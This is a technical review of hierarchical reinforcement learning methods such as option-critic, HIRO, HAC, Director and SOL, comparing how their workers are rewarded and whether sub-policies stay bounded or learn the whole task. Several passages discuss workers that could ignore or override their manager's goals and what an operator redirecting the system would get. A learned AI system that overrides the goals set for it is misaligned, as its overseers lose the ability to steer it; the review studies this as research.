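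Training on the maze still changed the worker's skills. Beforehand, the ant's skills were general ways of moving about. Afterwards, one skill walked straight ahead and another turned right, the two movements the C-shaped maze required. HAAR learned faster than an earlier method that started from the same skills and kept them frozen, and it finished with better results on all three tasks tested. In the swimmer's maze, it reached a success rate of almost 100% in fewer than 200 rounds of training. An ant that started with only the trained worker also learned a mirrored maze and a spiral one much faster than an ant trained from scratch, which suggests that the worker had learned to walk and turn rather than memorised a route. However, the mazes were simple and similar, and each learning curve in the main comparison averages only five runs.

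*Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Alippi and Cini, 2025) extends this reward to many agents and more levels. A top manager sets goals for sub-managers, which set goals for workers. Each worker's reward is its sub-manager's advantage, divided over the steps for which the goal holds. A sub-manager's reward is a share of the top manager's advantage plus the environment reward that the worker collects under the goal. With only two levels, workers get the top manager's advantage directly. Marzi and colleagues prove that each level's objective agrees with the overall task, under much the same conditions as Li and colleagues, and they too train all levels together in practice.

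They also tested workers that get the environment's reward in addition to their usual reward. In one test, ten agents look for food in a grid. An agent that eats its food gets a reward immediately. An agent that delivers the food to a fixed place gets no immediate reward but makes the episode last longer, which gives the whole team time to collect more. The table shows average returns over eight runs at three levels of difficulty.

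| Worker's reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's advantage only | 1467 | 1221 | 1168 |
| Manager's advantage plus environment reward | 1682 | 768 | 381 |
| Environment reward only | 565 | 446 | 375 |

Workers that never received the environment's reward directly did about three times as well on the hard version as workers that did. On the easy version the mixture of the two rewards looks best, but the runs varied so much that its lead over the manager's advantage alone means little. The gap on the hard version probably arises because the benefit of delivering food comes late, and a worker trained on its own reward learns to eat much more easily than to deliver. The manager's advantage rewards delivery sooner, because the prospect of a longer episode raises the manager's value estimate within a few steps.

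In FeUdal Networks, the worker did better with the task reward than without it, which seemed to show the opposite. But the purely feudal worker's reward contained no information about the task beyond the goal itself, whereas a worker rewarded with the manager's advantage indirectly receives information about the task's long-run return. Withholding the task reward keeps the manager's objective from the worker only if the replacement reward does not depend on the manager's value estimates.

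Marzi and colleagues have some direct evidence on those estimates from a second task, in which teams of robots earn reward for visiting new parts of a map. Adding or substituting the environment reward made little difference (121 for the advantage alone with seven robots, against 117 for either alternative). Returns fell when they removed the sub-managers' value estimates from the workers' reward, and they suggest that workers need these estimates to steer towards the overall goal. The removal was only partial, since the top manager's advantage, with its own value estimates, still reached the workers through the sub-managers' rewards. Using the estimates for only the first part of a trajectory worked better than using them throughout, perhaps because robots in this task change supervisors as they move and later estimates may concern a different sub-manager's goals.

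These workers also see more than HAAR's do, since each one acts on its local observations and its neighbours' messages as well as its goal. The limit on information that kept the ant's worker bounded is therefore much weaker here. A forager that can see the food and the delivery point, and has learned from an estimate of the team's whole future reward, could deliver food even when its goal points elsewhere.

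## Sub-policies trained entirely on the task's return

Rewarding a worker with the manager's advantage trains it on the long-run return indirectly. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) trains workers on that return directly, with no other reward. Its workers are options, and its manager is a policy that picks the next option whenever one ends. The designer chooses the number of options but supplies no subgoals.

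These workers are trained on the manager's objective from the first update, so they can't acquire it later. The open question is whether several sub-policies with the same objective still divide the task between them. If they don't, one or more may become a policy for the whole task.

### What an option learns from

Option-critic learns three things in the same run: a policy for each option, a termination function β that gives each option's probability of ending in each state, and the manager's choice among options. The value of taking action a in state s while option o is running is

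Q(s, o, a) = r + γU(o, s′)

where r is the task reward for the step and s′ is the next state (with an average over next states if the outcome is uncertain). U is the value of arriving in s′ with option o still in charge:

U(o, s′) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) V(s′)

Q(s′, o) is the expected return if o keeps running, and V(s′) is the expected return if the manager chooses again. Both include rewards up to the end of the task. Ending the option therefore changes which sub-policy collects the later rewards, but the option's update includes those rewards either way.

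Option-critic uses the manager's long-run value at an option's exit, whereas the options that Sutton and colleagues trained on subgoals used a local subgoal value. In the two-door room, the option therefore learns to use the far door, as a worker with ALisp's exit value does. However, no surrounding program requires the option to leave the room.

The update for an option's policy follows the gradient

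Σ μ(s, o) Σ ∇π_o(a|s) Q(s, o, a)

The first sum runs over states and options, and the second over actions. The weight μ measures how often the agent is in state s with option o running, with later visits discounted. In effect, the update makes an action more likely if it leads to more task reward over the rest of the episode. Bacon and colleagues contrast this update with subgoal methods, which don't account for how a change inside one option affects the overall objective.

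In this setup, no reward depends on which option the manager picks, so a worker can't disobey the manager. The manager's choice is just an index, and it matters only as far as the options differ. If an operator tried to redirect the delivery robot by making the manager pick option 2 instead of option 1, the robot would switch to another sub-policy trained to deliver the same parcel.

The termination function has its own gradient:

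−Σ μ(s′, o) ∇β_o(s′) A(s′, o), with A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

A is the value of continuing the option minus the value of choosing again. If continuing is worth 4 and choosing again is worth 5, A is −1 and the update makes the option more likely to end there. If A is positive, the update makes the option less likely to end there.

In the first results, the options appeared to divide the work between them. Bacon and colleagues trained option-critic with four and eight options in FourRooms, a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The options became more likely to end near the doorways, although nobody had marked doorways as useful. After the goal moved at 1,000 episodes, option-critic recovered faster than two learners without options, averaged over 350 runs. With eight options, it also beat an established single-level learner on three of four Atari games. In a two-option system trained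 on *Seaquest*, a submarine game, one option specialised in sequences that used the up button and the other in sequences that used the down button.

### Two ways the division of labour disappears

With enough training, options tend to end at every step. Bacon and colleagues observed this, and their explanation was that single actions are enough to solve any task of this kind, so the return doesn't favor longer options. The termination gradient also pushes mostly toward ending options. If V is the value of the best available option, the advantage of continuing is zero for that option and negative for all others, so the update raises the termination probability β wherever another option looks better and never lowers it.

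Errors in the value estimates are enough to make options end early. Suppose two options both have a true value of 5 in some state. If the estimates are 5.01 and 4.99, the second option becomes more likely to end there. When the estimates later swap, the first becomes more likely to end. Eventually both options end almost every time the agent is in that state, although switching between them gains nothing.

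Training can also collapse so that one option does the whole task. If an option sees the full state and its network is large enough, it can represent the best policy for the entire task, and the return doesn't penalise this. Training probably reinforces the collapse, since the manager usually chooses the option with the highest value, which then gets most of the training. In *Attention Option-Critic*, Chunduru and Precup (2022) give a four-room grid example in which one of four options was in use 88% of the time, another 12%, and the other two never. They argue that when options have no subtask reward or other constraint, training will in the limit produce the best non-hierarchical policy.

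Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025) point out in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* that both collapses reduce the system to ordinary reinforcement learning. An option that lasts one step is a single action, and an option that never ends is a single policy.

When one option runs the whole task, the manager makes one decision and the worker makes all the others, so the worker is a long-horizon policy. When options end at every step, the manager can intervene at any time and each option controls one action at a time. But each option still learned its action from the full return, so it is less bounded than its one-step control suggests. If the manager stopped switching, the current option would keep acting for the task as well as it had learned to.

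Whether options divide up a task also depends on the task. Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, trained two options on simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. On the standard versions, one option built up momentum at the start of the episode and the other ran for the rest of it. In a version with slippery blocks, one option hopped along the clear stretches and both took part in crossing the blocks. Only the system with options learned to get past the blocks and keep going. Training also penalized switching between options, so the division of labour did not come from the return alone.

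### Penalising switches and reshaping the endings

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) proposed that penalty in *When Waiting is not an Option* and called it a deliberation cost. They argue that options are useful because choosing takes computation, which a purely return-based objective ignores. They therefore subtract η from the reward whenever an option ends. In the termination gradient, the advantage A becomes A + η, so an option becomes more likely to end only if a fresh choice is better by more than η.

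The cost favours long options because it is spread over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its discounted duration is 1/(1 − γκ) and its average cost per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, an option that always ends after one step costs η per step, while one with κ = 0.9 costs about 0.11η per step.

In *Amidar*, an Atari game played on a grid of paths, the options trained without the cost ended at every step. With it, they ran for long stretches and ended mostly at intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction. But the scores depended heavily on η. With the cost discounted like the task reward, the final score on *Asterix* was 1,950 with no cost, 700 at η = 0.010, 8,700 at 0.025 and 2,450 at 0.030. On *Hero* it was 2,625 with no cost, 0 at 0.005 and 19,745 at 0.030. Harb and colleagues explain that the effect of η depends on its size relative to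 the state values, so a game with many high rewards needs a larger η. *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed η with a learned cost for each state and option.

A high deliberation cost can also replace one collapse with the other. As η grows, fewer alternatives are good enough to justify a switch, until the first option just keeps running. In *The Termination Critic*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) found that options trained with the cost often had termination probabilities stuck at zero or one.

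Their own remedy takes the task reward out of the termination rule completely. The sub-policies still learn from the reward, but the termination function learns to make the option's final state predictable. It minimises the entropy of that state:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the option ends in state x. An option that ends with equal probability in any of 16 cells has an entropy of 4 bits, and one that always ends at the same doorway has an entropy of 0. The formula doesn't favour any particular state, but in a small test the training settled on the state that the option visited most.

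Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the termination critic with the deliberation cost in FourRooms, where the goal moved among eight places every 20 episodes. The manager's value estimates took the goal's location into account, but the options had no access to it under either method. The termination critic produced options that ended in small, distinct regions, and it learned faster across the settings they tried. The systems with a deliberation cost tended to collapse. Hiding the goal was therefore not enough to keep the options useful, although an option that can't see a moving goal can't solve the task alone.

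Predictable endings still allow two options to end in the same place. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) instead trains the termination function for diversity, using an estimate of which option was running, given its start and end states. Chunduru and Precup give each option a learned mask over the observation and train for both higher return and greater differences between the masks. In their four-room example, the four options were in use about 20%, 34%, 8% and 38% of the time.

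None of these remedies makes a worker bounded. The deliberation cost and the termination critic affect when an option ends, but its policy still learns from the return after that point. The deliberation cost also makes options run longer. Masks limit what an option can respond to, as HAAR's restricted inputs did, but they don't change its objective. These methods keep the options distinct, but distinct options can still pursue the whole task.

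### Removing the duration of options

In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) asked why option-critic improves as the number of options grows. The usual explanation is that options let the agent commit to longer courses of action. They tested this by forcing every option to end after each step, which removes that commitment but keeps the separate sub-policies and the manager.

Liu and Jing used FourRooms with 103 possible starting cells and the goal in the east doorway. The agent moved reliably in one version of the grid. In the other four it sometimes slipped to a neighbouring cell or jumped to a random one. In the main comparison each step gave a reward of −1, so the best policy was the shortest path. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of at most 1,000 steps, and they repeated every condition with the same 350 random seeds. They then froze the trained system, switched off random exploration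 inside the options, and calculated the exact expected number of steps to the goal. The table gives the results averaged over the five versions of the grid. The last column gives results for training with some random actions added inside the options.

| Options | Learned endings | Ending forced at every step | Ending forced, random actions added in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
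| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Going from one option to eight cut the expected number of steps by a factor of about eight, whether or not options could last longer than one step. At every number of options, the difference between the first two columns was small enough to be due to chance. So in this setting, temporal commitment did not produce the gain that option-critic's results had seemed to show.

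Learned endings did make a difference in another comparison, where the reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. With two options, systems with learned endings took 12% to 24% fewer steps than systems with forced endings in all five versions of the grid. With four options, the two were within 5% of each other, and with eight, the systems with learned endings took 11% to 37% more steps. Liu and Jing measured the average over the last 100 training episodes, when the agents were still exploring, so the reversal may partly reflect exploration rather than what the agents had learned. In two versions with neural networks and continuous positions, neither kind of ending was consistently better.

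Liu and Jing also offer a proof that a termination rule trained on return can't reliably help. They consider the rule that the gradient moves towards, under which an option continues only if it is worth more than a fresh choice. If the manager always picks the highest-valued option and the termination rule uses the same values, no option can be worth more than a fresh choice, so every option ends at every step. When the current option is already the best, the manager picks it again, so ending it doesn't change the return.

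The termination rule can do harm when it ignores the manager's exploration. In their example, a good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while a bad option always gives 1/2. The system tries each option twice at the start. With probability 1/16, the good option gives 0 both times, so its estimated value is 0. The manager adds a bonus for rarely tried options and will eventually propose the good one again. But the termination rule compares the raw estimates, 1/2 and 0, and keeps the bad option running, so the good option never gets a third trial that could correct its estimate. The expected loss relative to always using the good option is at least (T − 2)/64 after T steps, or about 15,600 after a million steps. If the manager chooses at every step instead, the expected loss over the same million steps is at most about 890.

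This is a worst case in a deliberately simple model. Liu and Jing give another example in which the same rule helps, because the current option is the best one and the rule prevents wasteful exploration. Option-critic explores by picking options at random, without such a bonus, and its termination probabilities change gradually. The proof therefore rules out a general guarantee for return-trained endings, but they may still help, as they seemed to with two options.

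In the forced-ending system, choosing an option and then an action at every step is equivalent to choosing one option-action pair, so Liu and Jing can treat the whole hierarchy as a single-level learner with a larger set of actions.

### States stuck on a wrong action

Liu and Jing offer an explanation other than commitment, tracing the benefit of extra options to a fault in how each option learns. Option-critic's original settings in FourRooms turn small differences in estimated value into very large differences in probability. Starting from four equally likely actions, a single update with an advantage of 0.008 raises the chosen action's probability to about 0.71, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it to about 0.999. After that, the option almost never tries the other three actions, and the update for the chosen one is almost zero. Because value estimates are poor early in training, the option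 often settles on a bad action and keeps choosing it, a problem Liu and Jing call *policy necrosis*.

The test was whether each option's preferred action in each cell shortened the path to the goal. In the version of the grid with the most random jumps, a typical option preferred a wrong action in about 59% of cells. The figure was the same for systems with one option and with eight, so adding options didn't improve the individual options.

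Extra options did make it less likely that every option was wrong in the same cell. That happened in 59% of cells with one option, 36.5% with two, 15.5% with four and 3.9% with eight. The manager therefore usually had an option that moved the right way, but with eight options it still chose a wrong one in 42.7% of cells even though a right one was available.

Restoring exploration inside the options removed most of the problem. With 10% random actions during training, a single option reached the goal in an average of 36.5 steps instead of 963.2, and its success rate rose from 3.7% to 99.9%. These results come from frozen policies run without the random actions, so the improvement was in what the option had learned. Adding more options then increased the number of steps, up to 85.0 with eight, probably because the sub-policies had to share the same amount of training and the manager had to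 learn to tell them apart.

Liu and Jing strengthened the causal claim with a further experiment. They trained a system for 500 episodes with reward only at the goal, then trained two identical copies for another 500, adding random actions to one. With one option, the copy with random actions ended at 55.4 expected steps, against 306.7 for the copy without them, and it was better on all 350 seeds. With eight options, the random actions made performance slightly worse (60.4 steps against 56.4), because the extra options had already hidden most of the fault.

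The neural-network versions showed a similar pattern. With one option and the original way of choosing actions, the agents averaged 977 and 970 steps in the two environments, close to the limit of 1,000. Adding occasional random actions reduced the averages to 299 and 250. Rewarding less predictable action choices, another common way to encourage exploration, reduced them to 207 and 156. With this reward, each increase in the number of options made the result worse.

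### Redundant policies or a division of labour

The single option that solves FourRooms is a whole-task policy that reaches the goal from nearly any cell and needs no manager. But a system with one option has no hierarchy, so this result mostly confirms that ordinary reinforcement learning can solve a small maze when it explores properly. The systems with several options are more informative because their sub-policies could have specialised.

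Liu and Jing's measure can't identify specialisation on its own, because it checks every option in every cell, including cells where the manager never uses it. An option that handled only the western rooms perfectly would count as wrong in most of the eastern ones, and so would an option that had failed to learn there. The overlap between the options' errors separates the two cases better, because options that divide the work should be wrong together less often than if their errors were independent. For example, if two options each work in a different half of the grid, each is wrong in 50% of cells, but they are never wrong together. If their errors were independent, they would be wrong together in 25% of cells.

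The options instead made errors in the same cells more often than chance would predict. With two options, each wrong in about 59% of cells, independent errors would coincide in about 35% of cells, but they coincided in 36.5%. With eight options, all eight would be wrong in 1.5% of cells by chance, but they were all wrong in 3.9%. Liu and Jing calculated that eight options were equivalent to about six independent ones in this setting, and to about four when the only reward was at the goal. The options therefore look like repeated, partly failed attempts to learn the same whole-task policy, with the manager choosing between them in each cell. That explanation also fits the finding that extra options stopped helping once a single option could learn properly.

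The evidence comes from a very small setting, however. The grid experiments store each option as a table of 104 cells by four actions, which is enough to hold a policy for the entire task, and the neural-network versions use the same floor plan with no more than eight options. A single policy may not be enough in a larger task with distinct parts, as with the robot that had to hop along and cross slippery blocks. Liu and Jing acknowledge that their error measure requires knowing which actions are acceptable in each state, which is possible in a solvable maze but not in most environments. They also note that the point at which extra options stop helping depends on how the options train together. They did not test the deliberation cost or the termination critic, and they leave open whether their argument applies to either, since both change the objective used in the proof.

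The goal also stayed in one doorway throughout these experiments, and no option received a subgoal. The options therefore had no local instructions that training could teach them to ignore, and no incentive to distinguish reaching a doorway from reaching the goal. These results are good evidence about workers trained only on the task's return, but they don't predict how a worker would behave if its reward depended on reaching a state its manager chose.

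## Workers rewarded only for reaching subgoals

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO, in which the manager chooses a target state and the worker's reward depends only on how close it gets to that state. HIRO applies the reward hiding of the 1993 feudal scheme to two neural networks that train together. Several other systems share this arrangement but differ in what the subgoals are and in how the manager learns while its worker keeps changing.

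### Rewarding the worker for distance

HIRO's test tasks use a simulated four-legged ant that moves by applying forces to its joints. Every 10 steps the manager outputs a goal g, which is the change it wants in the ant's position and joint angles. After each action the worker receives

r_t = −‖s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}‖

The double bars stand for distance, so the reward is minus the distance between the target, s_t + g_t, and the state the ant has reached. For example, if a robot on square 0 of a corridor has the goal of moving 8 squares forward, a step to square 1 earns −7 and a step back to square −1 earns −9. Between the manager's decisions, a fixed rule subtracts each movement from the goal so that the target stays in place. After the step to square 1, the goal becomes 7 squares.

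The manager learns from the task reward, summed over the 10 steps. In the three navigation tasks, the reward at each step is minus the ant's distance from a target location. In one of these tasks, Ant Push, a movable block stands between the ant and the target. If the ant walks straight ahead, it pushes the block until it blocks the route, so it has to go left around the block and push it to the right. Going left temporarily lowers the task reward because it takes the ant further from the target. A worker trained on the task reward with a short horizon would therefore tend to walk straight ahead. HIRO's worker gets more reward for going left whenever the manager sets a subgoal to the left.

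In HIRO, however, the worker observes the same state as the manager, which includes the target's location in the navigation tasks, according to Nachum and colleagues. Only the reward discourages the worker from bypassing the manager.

The table compares HIRO with three alternatives on the ant tasks. The Ant Gather score is the number of apples collected minus the number of bombs touched, and the other tasks use success rate. Each number is the average of the best policy's score from each of 10 runs.

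| System | Ant Gather | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| HIRO with a direction reward like that of FeUdal Networks | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| HIRO with three main features of FeUdal Networks | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Skills trained first, then frozen | 1.92 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Nachum and colleagues attribute much of the gap to using raw states as goals. The worker gets a useful reward from the first step, whereas goals in a learned latent space mean little until that space has been learned. They had no official code for FeUdal Networks, so they copied selected features into their own system. Those features didn't include the worker's share of the task reward, so the comparison doesn't test whether that share helps. They also tried several versions of option-critic, but none worked, which they explain by the difficulty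 of learning to walk from the task reward alone.

### Old data and a changing worker

HIRO saves its experience and trains on it repeatedly. Old records remain valid for the worker because the outcome of a joint movement doesn't depend on which policy chose it. But the manager's actions are goals, and the outcome of setting a goal depends on the worker that pursues it.

Suppose the manager makes a decision every two steps, and early in training it ordered the corridor robot to move 8 squares. The unskilled worker moved one square per step and ended on square 2. The worker now covers half the remaining distance at each step, so the same order would take the robot to square 4 and then to square 6. If the manager trained on the old record, it would learn that ordering 8 gets the robot only to square 2.

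HIRO replaces the order in the old record with whichever of ten candidates would make the current worker repeat the recorded actions most closely. The candidates are the original order, the movement that actually happened, and eight random variations on that movement. For each candidate, HIRO computes what the current worker would have done at each recorded position, and it keeps the candidate with the smallest total squared difference from the recorded actions. The table shows four candidates for the corridor.

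| Candidate order | Current worker's moves at the recorded positions | Squared difference from the recorded moves (1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (original) | 4 and 3.5 | 15.25 |
| 3 | 1.5 and 1 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 1.25 and 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 2 (actual movement) | 1 and 0.5 | 0.25 |

HIRO would relabel the subgoal as 2.5. The manager then learns that setting a subgoal of 2.5 led to square 2 and to any task reward earned on the way.

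Relabelling changes only the manager's records. The worker still learns from the distance formula and receives no task reward. As in FeUdal Networks, the manager could learn to set subgoals that match what a worker that ignores them would do anyway, but the distance reward discourages this because the worker gets less reward when it moves away from the subgoal.

When Nachum and colleagues removed the relabelling, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on Ant Push and Ant Fall. In Ant Fall, the ant has to push a block into a chasm to get across.

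### Training the manager as if the worker were perfect

Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) solved the same problem differently in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*. Their system, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), trains each level as though the levels below it already worked perfectly. Each level gives the level below it a target state and up to H attempts to reach it. The basic reward at every level is −1 for each attempt that misses the target and 0 for one that reaches it. HAC also rewrites its experience to produce three more kinds of training record.

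A *hindsight action* replaces the state the manager asked for with the state the worker reached. In the corridor, the old order of 8 becomes 2, because a perfect worker told to move 2 squares would have ended on square 2. HIRO chose 2.5 because that order best reproduces the moves with the current worker, so its choice, unlike HAC's, changes as the worker changes.

A *hindsight goal* is a state the agent reached, which replaces the original goal in a copy of its training records. In an example from Levy and colleagues, a robot gets five moves per subgoal and never reaches a yellow flag. Copies of its records treat the last state it reached as the goal, so the final record contains a success. Likewise, if the worker misses its subgoal, a copy of its records treats the state after its fifth move as the subgoal and gives that move the success reward of 0. The worker therefore learns only to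 reach assigned states, and the flag matters to it only if the manager makes the flag its subgoal.

These two kinds of record cover only states that the worker has reached within its five moves, so the manager could overvalue distant targets because it would have no records of them failing. In *subgoal testing*, the worker sometimes has to carry out an order without random exploration. If it misses, the manager gets a penalty of −H, here −5, for that order. The table shows the manager's records from the robot example.

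| Manager's record | Order recorded | Goal recorded | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight action | State the worker reached | The flag | −1 |
| Hindsight goal | State the worker reached | Last state of the episode | −1, or 0 if the order reached that state |
| Failed subgoal test | State the manager asked for | The flag | −5 |

A target that no worker could reach in five moves gets only penalties, so its value falls to −5. A target that the current worker can't yet reach gets a mixture of hindsight records and penalties. If hindsight records alone would give it a value of −3 and one record in ten is a penalty, its value is 0.9 × −3 + 0.1 × −5 = −3.2. The manager therefore slightly favours orders that the worker can already carry out. It would also learn to avoid orders that a worker refused to follow, because the penalty doesn't depend on why the worker missed.

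Levy and colleagues tested hierarchies of up to three levels on grid mazes and simulated robots. Three levels beat two, and two beat a single-level agent, on every task. HAC also clearly outperformed HIRO on the three robot tasks where they compared them. But HIRO lacks hindsight goals, which help when success is rare, so that result doesn't show which relabelling method is better. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two methods within a single system on a U-shaped ant maze. HIRO's version outperformed HAC's over five runs, and both learned faster than a system without relabelling. Both methods affect how well the manager learns to use its worker, but the worker's reward still depends only on its subgoal.

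### Goals in a learned world model

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes Director, a system that has to learn from camera images what a useful goal looks like. Director learns a world model, a network that compresses images into a latent state of 1,024 numbers and predicts how that state will change. The manager and worker both train on trajectories that the world model generates. Because the current worker acts in these trajectories, the manager's goals need no relabelling.

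Every 8 steps, the manager picks a code made up of eight choices with eight possibilities each, which gives about 16.8 million combinations. A decoder turns the code into a latent state, and this becomes the worker's goal. The worker's reward compares the goal g with the state s that it reaches:

r = (g/m) · (s/m), where m is the larger of ‖g‖ and ‖s‖

If s and the goal point the same way and are equally long, the reward is 1. If s points the same way but is half as long, the reward is 0.5. FeUdal Networks would give full reward in both cases because its goals specify only a direction.

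The manager maximises task reward, weighted at 1.0, plus an exploration reward for reaching unfamiliar states, weighted at 0.1. In the standard version of Director, the worker is rewarded only for reaching the manager's subgoals. Hafner and colleagues tested this version on four mazes in which a simulated ant sees through its own camera and earns task reward only while it is at the maze's goal. Director learned to solve all four, while DreamerV2, a strong single-level agent that also learns a world model, solved only the smallest. In other tasks, the agent had to step on three to six coloured pads in the right order and got no task reward until it finished the sequence. Director solved all of these too, while a single-level agent with an exploration bonus failed completely on six pads.

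A goal horizon of 8 steps didn't keep the worker's behaviour short. The manager can choose states much further away, and it often learned to choose the most distant ones the worker could reach. In one ant maze, the manager used fewer intermediate goals later in training, as the worker learned to cover longer distances. The worker therefore learned to act over longer stretches without ever receiving task reward.

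The subgoals can also contain the task's objective. Hafner and colleagues decoded the goals into images and found that in the video game *Pong*, the manager set goals that showed a higher score, which the worker reached by outplaying its opponent. The worker was following its subgoal, but that subgoal was to do well at the task, so in this game the worker did nearly everything the manager's objective required. If an operator replaced the goal with an image of a lower score, a bounded worker should start losing, but Hafner and colleagues did not test this.

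Hafner and colleagues also tested a variant whose worker learned from both returns, with a weight of 1.0 on the goal return and 0.5 on the task return. The standard version already learned many of the ordinary benchmark tasks, including Atari games and simulated robots, but fell somewhat short of DreamerV2. Adding the task reward closed this gap. The variant's median human-normalized score on 55 Atari games was higher than DreamerV2's, and it also did better on some of the robot tasks. Hafner and colleagues concluded that the worker's task reward mattered less than they had expected. This agrees only partly with the FeUdal Networks results, where a worker trained only on subgoal rewards scored below one trained on both subgoal and task rewards.

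They added the task reward because the worker might need it to fill in details that the manager's goals leave out. This is plausible for a manager that sets a goal only every 8 steps, but as with FeUdal Networks, the scores can't rule out that the worker overrides unhelpful goals.

### Where the advantage of a hierarchy comes from

If a system needs a bounded worker to perform well, training puts some pressure on the worker to stay bounded. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) examined what hierarchies contribute, using four tasks in which a simulated ant navigates or pushes blocks. HIRO did well on them, while single-level agents made almost no progress.

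A hierarchy might help mainly by making learning easier or by widening exploration. To separate the two, Nachum and colleagues first varied the goal horizon separately for training and data collection. HIRO normally uses 10 steps for both. The training horizon only had to be longer than one step. Longer horizons in data collection tended to help on three of the four tasks, but even a horizon of one step often produced real progress.

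They then trained a single-level "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. This agent drew 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's. With task rewards summed over three steps, it performed about as well as the hierarchy on every task except the maze, where it was slightly worse. A single policy trained partly on the hierarchy's experience could therefore learn nearly everything the hierarchy had learned.

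The last experiment removed the hierarchy. One method switched at random between an agent trained on the task reward, which it chose 80% of the time, and one trained to reach random locations. Another trained five agents on the task reward and picked one at random every few steps. Each method matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from better exploration.

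On these tasks, a policy for the whole task does about as well as a manager with a goal-reaching worker, provided the policy has good data. If joint training shifted the system from one arrangement to the other, its scores might not change. The evidence covers only a few ant tasks and hierarchies with a fixed goal horizon. Nachum and colleagues note that they didn't test transfer to new tasks, where a reusable worker might be more useful.

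They also combined the manager and worker into one network with separate outputs, and performance fell consistently. They took this as support for keeping goal-reaching and task-solving in separate networks.

### Hand-written rewards and billions of steps

*Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, by Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), introduces SOL, a hierarchical method trained on up to 30 billion steps. Earlier hierarchical agents typically trained on millions. SOL is fast partly because the manager and all the options share a single network, with an extra input that indicates which policy to run. Similar sharing had hurt HIRO, but the two systems differ in so many ways that the results don't directly conflict.

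In SOL, the designer writes a reward function for each option. The manager picks an option and how long to run it, from 1 to 128 steps, and learns from the task reward. Henaff and colleagues tested SOL mainly on *NetHack*, a difficult dungeon game in which a successful run can last tens of thousands of steps. One option was rewarded for increases in the game score and the other for increases in health. The manager was also rewarded for increases in score, so only the health option had a different reward from the manager's.

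| Agent | Rewards used | Result on *NetHack* |
|---|---|---|
| Single-level | Score | Levelled off |
| Single-level | Score and health combined | About the same |
| Hierarchy, all options trained on the task reward | Score | About the same |
| SOL | Score for one option, health for the other | Higher, and still rising after 30 billion steps |

The third row has incentives close to option-critic's, and the hierarchy gained nothing from them. Adding health to a single-level agent's reward didn't help either, probably because it discouraged fighting and exploring. SOL avoided this by keeping the two rewards in separate policies and having the manager choose when to run each one. The same pattern held for two other *NetHack* characters.

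The separation matters in a smaller game where the agent has to fight a horde of zombies and retreat to a temple to heal. Healing takes dozens of steps and earns no points, but it lets the agent survive later fights. The other agents stopped improving at about five kills, while SOL went on to do much better. Its health option didn't need to learn that healing leads to more kills, because the manager learned that.

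Choosing the option also gives an operator more control here than in option-critic. If the operator forced the manager to select the health option, the system would run a policy trained to gain health, not points. With the score option, it would run a policy trained on the manager's own reward.

SOL's advantage was not universal, since single-level agents succeeded on the standard mazes for a simulated point once they had trained for long enough. Henaff and colleagues also designed a maze in which the agent starts near the goal but behind a wall, and has to move away from the goal first. SOL reached roughly 70% success there, while the other methods stayed at zero. The researchers had given SOL options for moving in each of the four directions, so the result is evidence for hierarchy combined with well-chosen rewards.

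### Training the worker first and freezing it

Designers can keep the worker from changing while the manager learns by training the worker first and then freezing it. Nachum and colleagues tried this with HIRO, training the worker for 2 million steps on random goals before freezing it and training only the manager. Joint training did better on the harder navigation tasks, which need different movements at different stages. The frozen worker did significantly better on Ant Gather, where the movements are much the same throughout. The older system in the earlier table that froze its skills also did acceptably on Ant Gather but failed on the other three tasks.

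Henaff and colleagues point out a more general difficulty with training skills separately. The agent needs to practise each skill in the situations where it will use it, but it may have to master other skills to reach those situations. For example, a worker can't practise on the second half of a maze until it has crossed the first half.

Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023) avoided some of this by using human data in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*. In a simulated 3D world, one person typed instructions and another followed them by controlling an avatar. A worker learned to imitate the second person's movements, given the images and the instructions. The researchers then froze the worker and trained a manager to issue an instruction every 8 steps. The manager learned both by imitating the first person's instructions and from the task reward.

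In the four test tasks, the agent had to get an apple from behind a gate by placing an object of the right colour on a sensor. A single-level agent with access to the same data learned the two easy tasks but not the two hard ones, which included distracting objects. The hierarchy learned all four when its manager was trained on both imitation and task reward. With only one of these signals, the manager learned none of the tasks in the time allowed.

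Freezing the worker also kept the instructions readable. Ahuja and colleagues note that the two levels couldn't develop a code unreadable to people during training, because the worker could follow only the kind of instructions people had given. The manager still adapted to its worker's behavior. It used "Drop it" more often in the hard tasks, possibly to correct the worker after it picked up the wrong object.

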